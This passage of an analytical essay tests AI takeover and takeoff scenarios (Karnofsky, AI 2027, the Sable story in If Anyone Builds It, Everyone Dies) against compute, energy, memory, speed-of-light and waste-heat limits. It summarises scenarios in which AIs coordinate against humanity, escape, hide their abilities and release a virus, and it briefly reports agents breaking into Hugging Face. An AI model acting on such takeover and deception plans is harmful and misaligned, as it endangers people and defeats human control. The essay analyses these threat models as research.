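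The functional method takes the compute that existing software needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because it's unclear what the visual cortex is doing and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

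The limit method applies the Landauer limit to the brain's 20 watts. Assuming ten erasures per FLOP, this allows at most 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more compute than such bounds suggest, though he doesn't consider the method airtight. His fourth method, which he hadn't vetted, uses how much information parts of the brain send to one another.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He calls these subjective judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

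The estimate covers only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took a billion times as many to train. A computer can also run out of memory before it runs out of processing power. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every connection strength in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

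### Chips and copies

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation that went into training could then run copies for a total of

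10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Several hundred million copies could therefore work for about a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and he expects the copies to earn money and rent more hardware. He gives no figure for power or thinking speed. At his 10^14 FLOP per second, 300 million copies need 3 × 10^22 FLOP per second, the peak output of 30 million H100s.

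*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has fewer copies that think faster. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and in one of the two endings AI systems take over. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The leading company would use 15 to 20 million of these and about 10 gigawatts of power. Only 6 per cent of its compute would go to running AI researchers, enough for about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A more detailed table lists 600,000 copies that each produce 430 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second.

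The power figure looks reasonable so far. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data-centre capacity was 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

The number of copies depends on a more speculative assumption about better algorithms. Six per cent of the company's compute is about a million H100s, or 10^21 FLOP per second. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million people, so each person's worth of thought gets only 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, a fiftieth of the brain estimate of 10^15. Dean expects algorithms to improve so much during 2027 that the best model shrinks to a fifth of its size while becoming far more capable. Without that improvement, if each person's worth of thought took 10^15 FLOP per second, the copies would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP per second, at least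 two and a half times the company's total compute.

In the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, the AI is called Sable, and its maker, Galvanic, runs it overnight on hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling, quotes the book's arithmetic. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of words. It produces 100 vectors per second on each of 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) for 16 hours:

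100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 vectors

If each vector is worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think them all. By that measure, Sable does about as much thinking in one night as six million people do in a day. If its GPUs are H100s, they supply 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, the equivalent of only 200,000 brains. They would draw about 200 megawatts if each H100 uses one kilowatt, as Dean assumes.

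Sable needs much less hardware once it escapes. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists its stolen program at eight terabytes and the hardware it then acquires at 2,000 GPUs. If these were H100s with 90 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold more than 20 copies. At a kilowatt per chip, they would use two megawatts. But this small centre coordinates many other copies running on the computers of Galvanic's customers, so the plot needs more compute than Sable controls directly.

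In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a type of AI system rather than a takeover plot. He expects that the resources used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, each able to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the number of copies matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. On a high reading of his figures, ten million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as a billion people.

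### How fast one copy can think

These authors use different figures for human thinking speed. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks ten words per second. Yudkowsky and Soares assume 200 words per minute, or about 3.3 per second. By their figure, the copies in *AI 2027* would think 150 times as fast as a person.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that much higher speeds are possible on 2025 hardware. A fast neuron fires about 100 times per second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one firing takes 1,000 transistor switches, one after another. A chip that makes a billion switches per second could then reproduce a million firings per second in sequence, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They offer this to show what is physically possible, not to estimate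 what simulating a neuron takes. The calculation also leaves out computing whether the neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that needed a much longer chain of switches.

Fast thinking requires enough computing power as well as a short chain of steps. If a mind running at human speed needs 10^15 FLOP per second, one running 10,000 times faster needs 10^19 FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100s working on the same train of thought.

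Dean's forecast shows how much total output falls when each copy of a model runs faster. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's stored parameters from memory, but one read can serve many copies if the chip runs them together. With 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. It could instead spread each model over ten chips and run only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth. Even these faster copies would run at only 135 times human speed on Dean's measure.

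The speed of light sets a further limit. Dean's model has 250 layers, and each token has to pass through them in order. Suppose that the chips running one copy extend over ten metres and have to send one signal across that distance at every layer. Each token then takes at least

250 × 10 metres ÷ (3 × 10^8 metres per second) ≈ 8.3 × 10^-6 seconds

so the copy can produce at most 120,000 tokens per second, or 12,000 times human speed at ten words per second. Over 100 metres, the maximum is 1,200 times human speed. With this design, a mind the size of a room could just reach the 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, and a mind the size of a warehouse could not. A design with fewer layers, or one that seldom sent signals across the whole machine, would allow more.

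### Better thinkers or only more of them

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AIs that think better than humans, as well as on having many of them. A million ordinary programmers would not lead to the same events, however fast they worked. Dean labels the models of late 2027 "Artificial Superintelligence" and has them speed up AI research by a factor of 2,000.

Karnofsky deliberately leaves superhuman thinkers out of his argument. The AI copies he describes have the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. They earn money, exploit security holes, recruit human allies and set up a headquarters that people can't easily shut down. The argument depends heavily on the AIs coordinating, which he assumes at the start. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI systems that balance one another, and answers that the total resources of AIs and humans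 are what matter. That answer works only if the AIs take the same side. If some defend people, we can infer little about who would win from the number of copies.

He also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a small share of the available computers. A single AI there might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then keep growing. By his figures, the first copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of an H100's output, so this version of the takeover needs very little hardware to begin.

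Sable falls somewhere between *AI 2027* and Karnofsky's argument. It is better than people at some things from the start. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but avoids doing so because a proof would attract attention. Yet it cannot redesign its own mind without risking a change in its goals, and according to SuperSummary it does not become superintelligent until three years after its creation. People have largely lost control before it starts improving itself, because it has secretly released a virus that causes cancer and the survivors depend on copies of Sable for treatment and labour.

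In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that an immediate jump to superintelligence would also have been plausible. By contrast, AI in Context's video retelling replaces the single mind with many separate copies that reason in ordinary tokens. AI in Context made the changes partly for simplicity, and concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover.

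Nobody can reliably estimate how many FLOP better thinking would require. A superhuman scientist might need a thousand times as much compute as an ordinary one, or just a better algorithm on the same chips. The numbers below are therefore for running many human-level minds, and they scale in proportion to the number of copies and their speed.

### A million minds

Take a million minds, each equivalent to a human brain and thinking at human speed. They need

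10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 FLOP per second

At Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule for today's chips, the power is

10^21 ÷ 10^13 = 10^8 watts, or 100 megawatts

At the Landauer limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, they would need about 30 watts, slightly more than one human brain uses. If each FLOP took 24 erasures instead of ten, they would need about 70 watts.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This was not a takeover, but for scale, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents in the incident.

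In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. By November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranked a site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, still at 946. These figures count only the power that the computing equipment can already draw and exclude planned construction. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

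Epoch AI (2026) estimates Colossus 2's computing capacity at 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That is enough for 1.5 million brain-equivalents, given the necessary software and memory, and at 946 megawatts it implies about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 100 watts per mind, the site could run more than nine million, but present hardware is not that efficient. Dean gives similar numbers. He allows 1,000 watts of data-centre power for an H100 and 3,300 for a chip six times as fast that he expects in 2027, which means 1 to 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a million minds need between 550 and 1,000 megawatts. Dean counts 16-bit FLOP and includes the power that a data centre uses outside its chips, whereas the figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule is for 8-bit FLOP, which take less energy.

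*But won't we run out of data*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, points out that a whole human body runs on about 100 watts, so a million people use about 100 megawatts. Machines running at 10^13 FLOP per joule would match that figure, while current data centres need five to ten times as much power. The same page notes that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware has been growing by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the gap would close in five to seven years.

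Training takes additional energy. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP would take 28 terawatt-hours, about what a three-gigawatt power station produces in a year. At the Landauer limit, it would take about 9,000 kilowatt-hours, which a large house might use in a year.

### The margins

Charging 10^15 FLOP per second for each person's worth of thinking, whatever hardware the authors give, puts the accounts on the same footing:

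| | Million minds | Sable, overnight run | AI 2027 | Karnofsky's copies | Amodei's copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 300 million | 10 million |
| Speed (person = 1) | 1 | 30 | 50 | 1, assumed | 100 |
| FLOP per second | 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Power at 10^13 FLOP per joule | 100 MW | 600 MW | 5 GW | 30 GW | 100 GW |

For Sable, the number of copies is the number of GPUs. The book describes it as something like 200,000 brains that share their memories.

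The margins also depend on how FLOP convert into the units of each physical limit. For the speed limit, one FLOP counts as a million operations, several times the 148,000 transistor-cycles per FLOP of an H100. For the Landauer limit, one FLOP counts as ten erasures, and the machine has the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2. For memory, each copy has its own 10,000 terabytes (8 × 10^16 bits), which is Izhikevich's figure. This is very generous, since copies of the same AI can share most of what they store. For the speed of light, each copy runs on a ten-metre machine with 250 layers, as above.

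The entries below are margins in orders of magnitude.

| Ceiling | Million minds | Sable, overnight run | AI 2027 | Karnofsky's copies | Amodei's copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, one joule of usable energy (3 × 10^33 operations per second) | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Speed limit, one kilogram of ordinary matter (10^40) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Speed limit, ultimate laptop (5 × 10^50) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 20.7 |
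| Landauer limit, 946 megawatts (3 × 10^28 FLOP per second) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Memory, one kilogram of ordinary matter (10^25 bits) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Memory, ultimate laptop (2 × 10^31 bits) | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Speed of light, ten-metre machine (120,000 tokens per second) | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Only the memory for Karnofsky's copies has a negative margin. Three hundred million separate sets of connection strengths come to 2.4 × 10^25 bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, these would not fit into one kilogram of matter, but they would fit into two and a half. This limit doesn't affect Karnofsky's argument, which assumes large data centres.

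The speed of light is the physical limit that comes closest to mattering for the other accounts. A copy cannot get around it by using more chips, because they make the machine larger and signals take longer to cross it. If Sable were one mind, and every vector had to wait for a signal to cross a one-kilometre site at each of 250 layers, its margin would fall from 3.1 to 1.1. Keeping each copy small and having copies exchange results less often would reduce the delay.

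The limit in the Landauer row would not apply to reversible computing. Even without reversible computing, the computing in each account could run on the power of one existing data centre if engineers could build chips that came near the Landauer limit. The margins of 4.5 to 7.5 in that row depend on hardware that nobody knows how to make, so they are not evidence that a takeover is feasible soon.

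### If a brain needs a thousand times more

If Carlsmith's figure is a thousand times too low, matching one brain would take 10^18 FLOP per second, which is above the range he finds plausible. All the margins for the speed limit and the Landauer limit would fall by three orders of magnitude but stay positive. The smallest, for Amodei's copies on a single joule, would fall from 3.5 to 0.5, and the smallest in the Landauer row from 4.5 to 1.5. If each brain also needs a thousand times more memory, Karnofsky's copies would take 2.4 tonnes of Lloyd's ordinary matter instead of 2.4 kilograms, still much less than the equipment in a data centre weighs.

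A millionfold error in the estimate of the compute needed to match a brain would change the result. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. At that level, the Landauer margins of *AI 2027*, Karnofsky's copies and Amodei's copies become negative, so an irreversible computer limited to 946 megawatts could not run these AIs, however well it was engineered. More power would make them possible. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 10 gigawatts at the Landauer limit, which is what Dean expects a single company to use in 2027.

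The Landauer limit can't be much more of an obstacle than that, because human brains are subject to it too, and 300 million of them run on about 6 gigawatts. If a calculation implies that the same thinking physically requires vastly more energy, then either its FLOP estimate is too high or the machine it describes wastes energy that the brain doesn't.

For present-day chips, by contrast, a factor of a thousand matters a great deal. If each mind needed 10^18 FLOP per second, Colossus 2 could run only 1,500 of them instead of 1.5 million. At the efficiency Dean expects, a million would need 550 to 1,000 gigawatts, and he puts total US power capacity at 1,280 gigawatts. Any takeover that relies on large numbers of human-level copies in the next few years would then need much better algorithms or have to wait for much better chips.

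## How far a takeoff could run, and what would stop it first

In a takeoff, AI systems would develop better algorithms and design better chips themselves. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues published what they call a rough research note on how far this could go. They measure every improvement as growth in effective compute, so they can add up the orders of magnitude from different sources.

### Software, chips and energy

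Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. AI systems can write better AI software, including training methods, artificial training data and ways to use more computation while a model works on an answer. They can also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them.

For chip technology, the estimate rounds the 6.5 orders of magnitude between today's chips and the Landauer limit down to 6. The present kind of chip can deliver only about 2 of those.

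For chip production, Davidson and colleagues ask how much energy AI chips could draw. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and 10 to 20 per cent of data centres run AI, so AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. That share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could also raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give

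100 × 3,000 = 300,000

or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5. Capturing the Sun's entire output would supply about a billion times more energy again, a further 9 orders of magnitude.

| Takeoff driven by | Software | Chip technology | Chip production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 12 | 6 | – | 18 |
| All three, on Earth | 12 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
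| All three, with all the Sun's energy | 12 | 6 | 14 | 32 |

The production term is the most secure of the three, because astronomers know the Sun's output well. The chip term is based on a law of physics, although reversible computing could improve chips by more than that term allows. The software term of 12, more than half of the 23, is not based on any physical law.

### Testing the software term

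Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person uses 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, about what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform in 30 years. They expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to take 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also assume that the trained model would get about as much out of each computation as a brain does. GPT-6 would then need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, leaving room for software to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

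Davidson and colleagues then argue that algorithms could learn much more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they learn from is poor. Evolution searched blindly for the brain's algorithms and had to build them out of living cells. People can work together only through language, which is slow. Davidson and colleagues use a companion study's estimate that removing these handicaps would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

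The figure of 10^29 now looks high. The largest published estimate of any model's training compute is near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though there are no published estimates for closed models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI training, calculates that even a 140-billion-dollar system built in 2028 would train models with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, half the assumed amount.

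Starting from 5 × 10^26 changes the first step to

log₁₀(5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^24) ≈ 2.7

The range for software becomes 6.7 to 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7. The four totals fall from 12, 18, 23 and 32 to about 10, 16, 21 and 30.

The lower totals may not be more accurate, because they assume that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP already gets as much out of each computation as a brain. If matching the brain's efficiency takes 200 times more training compute, the gap returns to five orders of magnitude. The figure for human learning is just as uncertain, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, moves it by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

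The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are even harder to check. A commenter on the companion study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, and pointed out that known physical limits such as Landauer's barely constrain the number. This is a good objection to the estimate's precision, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

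Physics guarantees that software improvement ends somewhere. A computer with n bits of memory can hold at most 2^n different programs, so one of them must be the best for any given task. For a single gigabyte, that number has more than two billion digits, and nobody can tell from it how much better the best program would be than today's software.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the *AI 2027* forecasters, extrapolates from AI performance on long programming tasks, without using the comparison with the brain. It then estimates how much AI systems will improve in research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Progress in the model eventually levels off as it approaches the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the takeoff fizzles out, and AI needs more compute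 to reach superintelligence. Better software alone might therefore not be enough, however many orders of magnitude it could gain in principle.

### From distance to time

Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate tenfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, growth of 23 orders of magnitude would take 23 years. A takeoff driven by software alone would take 12 years, and one that used all the Sun's energy would take 32.

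This calculation assumes that all three sources of growth last equally long, but at their separate rates they would run out at different times. Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and would cover the 5 orders of magnitude for chip production in less than 13 years. Algorithms improve threefold a year and would need 25 years to cover their 12 orders of magnitude. Computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year and would need 34 years to cover the 6 for chip technology. Growth would slow each time a source ran out, and the full 23 orders of magnitude would take about 34 years. These estimates are rough, because the rate for chip technology is measured per dollar rather than per joule, and spending is only a stand-in for the number of chips.

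A takeoff is faster because growth speeds up as AI improves. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, analyse the condition for runaway growth. Suppose that capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = a × I^p

where a sets the initial pace. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and each tenfold increase takes as long as the last. If p is greater than 1, each takes less time than the one before. Starting from I = 1, capability then becomes infinite after a time

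T = 1 ÷ (a(p − 1))

For example, if I is effective compute, initially growing tenfold a year (a = 2.3), and p is 1.1, then I becomes infinite after 4.3 years. It passes 12 orders of magnitude after about 4.1 years and 23 after about 4.3, so the last eleven take only three months. In a takeoff like this, the height of the ceiling has little effect on when it is reached. Lowering the software estimate by two orders of magnitude would end the takeoff about two months sooner if software drove it alone, and less than a week sooner if it ran to the full 23.

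The value of 1.1 is invented, but some forecasters expect growth much faster than tenfold a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude in the first year from software progress alone, which would take six years at the tenfold rate. AI developers could use the gain to run more copies, run them faster or make them more intelligent.

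Whether growth accelerates depends on whether researchers improve faster than research problems get harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing. If so, AI systems that took over all of this research could create far more advanced successors within months, without any new chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts more weight on research taste, and examines whether it improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

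Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, ran it with his own assumptions. It gave a 26 per cent chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's programming to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance in under three. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. So even a forecaster who takes a fast takeoff seriously thinks the transition will probably take at least a year.

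### Experiments and training runs

Even a takeoff that needs no new chips would need existing ones for experiments. A company could replace a thousand researchers with a million AI systems, but they would all have to test their ideas on the same hardware. Forethought treats this as one of two major obstacles to a software takeoff, along with the months it could take to train each new generation of AI, and expects both to slow progress.

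The system that *Slowdown After 2028* describes would perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore take

(5 × 10^28) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds

or 39 days at full output. Nine such runs fit into a year. To gain six orders of magnitude in that time, each generation would have to improve on the last by a factor of almost five. AI systems might shorten the wait by training smaller models or by improving existing ones without starting again, but they can't avoid it by thinking faster, because the chips set the pace.

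Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how such a delay limits a takeoff. He defines a number R, by analogy with the spread of a disease. It compares how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one generation to the next. If the delay between a gain and its effect on later research is τ, then even with unlimited research effort they can grow at a rate of at most

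ln R ÷ τ

With R = 2 and a delay of six months, a gain doubles every six months at best. Adding more AI researchers would not speed this up, but shortening the delay would. This limit, like the speed-of-light limit on a single copy's thinking, applies to steps that must happen one after another.

Burtsev also shows that a takeoff can end without reaching any physical limit. As researchers exhaust one approach, progress becomes harder and R falls back below 1. A new architecture or theory could then start another burst of growth.

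### When software outruns hardware

Better software may also need more hardware than anyone has built. Burtsev expresses this as physical headroom, the computing capacity available when software reaches human-level general AI (AGI) divided by the capacity that such an AI needs. A headroom of 2 means there is twice as much hardware as AGI requires.

He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and hardware capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 per year, or about 28 per cent annually. In the scenario he uses, software alone would take about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. He compares three starting points.

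With a headroom of 8, hardware stays ahead of software throughout. With 2, there is enough for AGI, but hardware falls behind on the way to superintelligence. Capacity has to grow another 50-fold, which takes

ln 50 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 15.6 years

so the shortage adds almost four years. With 0.75, there is too little hardware even for AGI. AGI arrives about a year late, and superintelligence follows some 18 years after that.

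Burtsev says that these values are assumptions, not estimates of what AGI or superintelligence would need. The result is sensitive to them. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware capacity has been growing by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes three years, and a headroom of 2 would be ample. But in another of Burtsev's scenarios, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. Even with hardware growing 3.75-fold a year, the headroom would have to be about 55 to prevent a delay. So hardware is more likely to hold back a fast takeoff than a slow one, provided that superintelligence needs much more compute.

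Much of the recent growth in hardware came from spending, which can't keep multiplying for long. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once companies can no longer increase their budgets, it expects growth to drop to 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase to take 22 years. Burtsev's 28 per cent a year is closer to this slower rate than to the recent one.

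Chip supply is a constraint as well as money. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, identified two bottlenecks in chip supply: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. It projected that chip-makers could supply between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, enough for a run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The highest FLOP estimate is 50 times the lowest, which shows how hard it is to predict chip supply even a few years ahead.

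For electricity, the main problem is time. According to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power by planning three to five years in advance. If a software takeoff lasted one year, a power station ordered on its first day would probably not generate electricity until after the takeoff had ended. AI systems might speed up the planning, but it would still take time for concrete to set and for factories to make the turbines.

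Jafari and colleagues prove that if limits on a data centre's power, cooling and data transfer cap the rate at which an AI can improve, its capability can't become infinite in a finite time. They suggest that operators could enforce this with power caps and compulsory tests before each expansion. But the theorem doesn't rule out the large, finite jump that worries people who fear a takeoff. An AI could improve a thousandfold and then level off without violating it. Better algorithms and more efficient chips could also improve an AI under a power cap, so an operator who wanted to prevent such a jump would need to limit those too.

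### From thinking to industry

Davidson and colleagues consider 23 orders of magnitude possible on Earth, and about five of these depend on factories, mines and power plants. Many forecasters assume that enough intelligent AI systems would get these facilities built quickly. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

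In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. It is less sure of a second claim in such forecasts, that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding up nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere, a structure that would collect most of a star's energy. The time needed must depend on how hard the technology is to develop (a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe, no matter who is trying), and hardly anyone has worked that out.

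Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI workers can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. People have calculated what a technology would require before anyone could build it. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that its precedents are hand-picked successes. The approach also avoids having to imagine a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could as well.

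People who expect an "industrial explosion" reply that AI can supply physical labour as well as ideas. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, which could make existing factories more productive, but only up to a point. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. From then on, industry could grow like a population, at a rate that depends on how long robots and factories take to copy themselves. Proponents generally expect this to start later than a software takeoff and to go more slowly, because copying a factory takes longer than copying a program.

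The 300,000-fold expansion in chip production is about 18 doublings. It would take about 18 years if industry doubled every year, and less than a year and a half if industry doubled every four weeks. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt to calculate a doubling time for a specific technology with explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks.

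Others point to biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI agrees this proves that physical things can double very fast, but considers it weak evidence about AI. Flies reproduce without the lithography machines that chipmaking requires. Binder's calculation is better evidence because a critic can check each part of it, but it covers a solar power system, which is much simpler than a chip factory. Until someone does a similar calculation for chips, it is unclear whether this part of a takeoff would take two years or twenty.

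### The heat the Earth can shed

If industry grew by several orders of magnitude, the Earth would get hotter. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the present waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. That is far less than the 2.7 watts per square metre from man-made greenhouse gases.

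Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface has to warm only a little to shed a lot more heat. If Q is the waste heat and the Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the new surface temperature comes to

T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

in kelvin, where 288 is roughly the present average. Waste heat would warm the Earth by one degree if energy use grew about 80-fold. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over six years.

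Davidson and colleagues consider a much larger expansion possible on Earth. If the world used 3,000 times as much energy as it does now, Q would be 120 watts per square metre, half of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If that energy came from nuclear fission or fusion, the formula gives a warming of about 31 degrees.

Davidson and colleagues assume solar power, which adds less heat but still adds some. Balbi and Lingam show that dark solar panels make the planet absorb more sunlight, because they reflect less than the Earth's average of about 30 per cent. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect energy that the Earth already receives, which is not quite right for solar panels. If the panels reflect 10 per cent of sunlight, the extra heat is 22 per cent of the energy they capture. The 3,000-fold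 expansion would then warm the Earth by about 8 degrees, even with perfectly efficient panels. Real panels would have to cover more ground and so would add more heat. If the factor of 3,000 refers to electricity alone, roughly a sixth of today's energy use, the warming is about 6 degrees with nuclear power and a little over 1 degree with ideal panels.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit much higher, at a "Kelvin Limit" where waste heat raises the surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this would happen at about 11,000 times present energy use. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew about 1 per cent a year, a planet like the Earth would lose its habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, the surface would reach the boiling point in less than 14 years. People could not survive anything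 close to that temperature, so the Kelvin Limit does not show how far industry could grow with humans still in charge.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* adds that better technology can't get around this limit. The Earth's capacity to shed heat does restrict how much energy a takeoff can use, but more efficient hardware could do far more computation with that energy. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses today would run 200 billion brain-equivalents. Near the Landauer limit, the same power would run three million times as many.

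Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will reduce waste heat elsewhere, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. Such savings can't exceed the 0.04 watts per square metre that people produce now, so they would be negligible compared with a 3,000-fold expansion.

Zhu and Zhu also consider moving data centres into orbit. This would keep the heat away from the Earth, but in a vacuum a data centre can cool itself only by radiation. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre, the size of the largest on Earth today, would need more than a square kilometre of panels radiating from both sides. Of the 32 orders of magnitude in the largest total, only the last nine require going into space, but every gigawatt used there would need a radiator of about that size.

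## Steps in takeover stories that physics does rule out

Running millions of AI copies is well within physical limits, but some of the feats people imagine for those copies, such as breaking any code or foreseeing everything, need more computation or faster signals than physics allows. In each case, the AI might be able to take over without the feat.

### Guessing a 256-bit key

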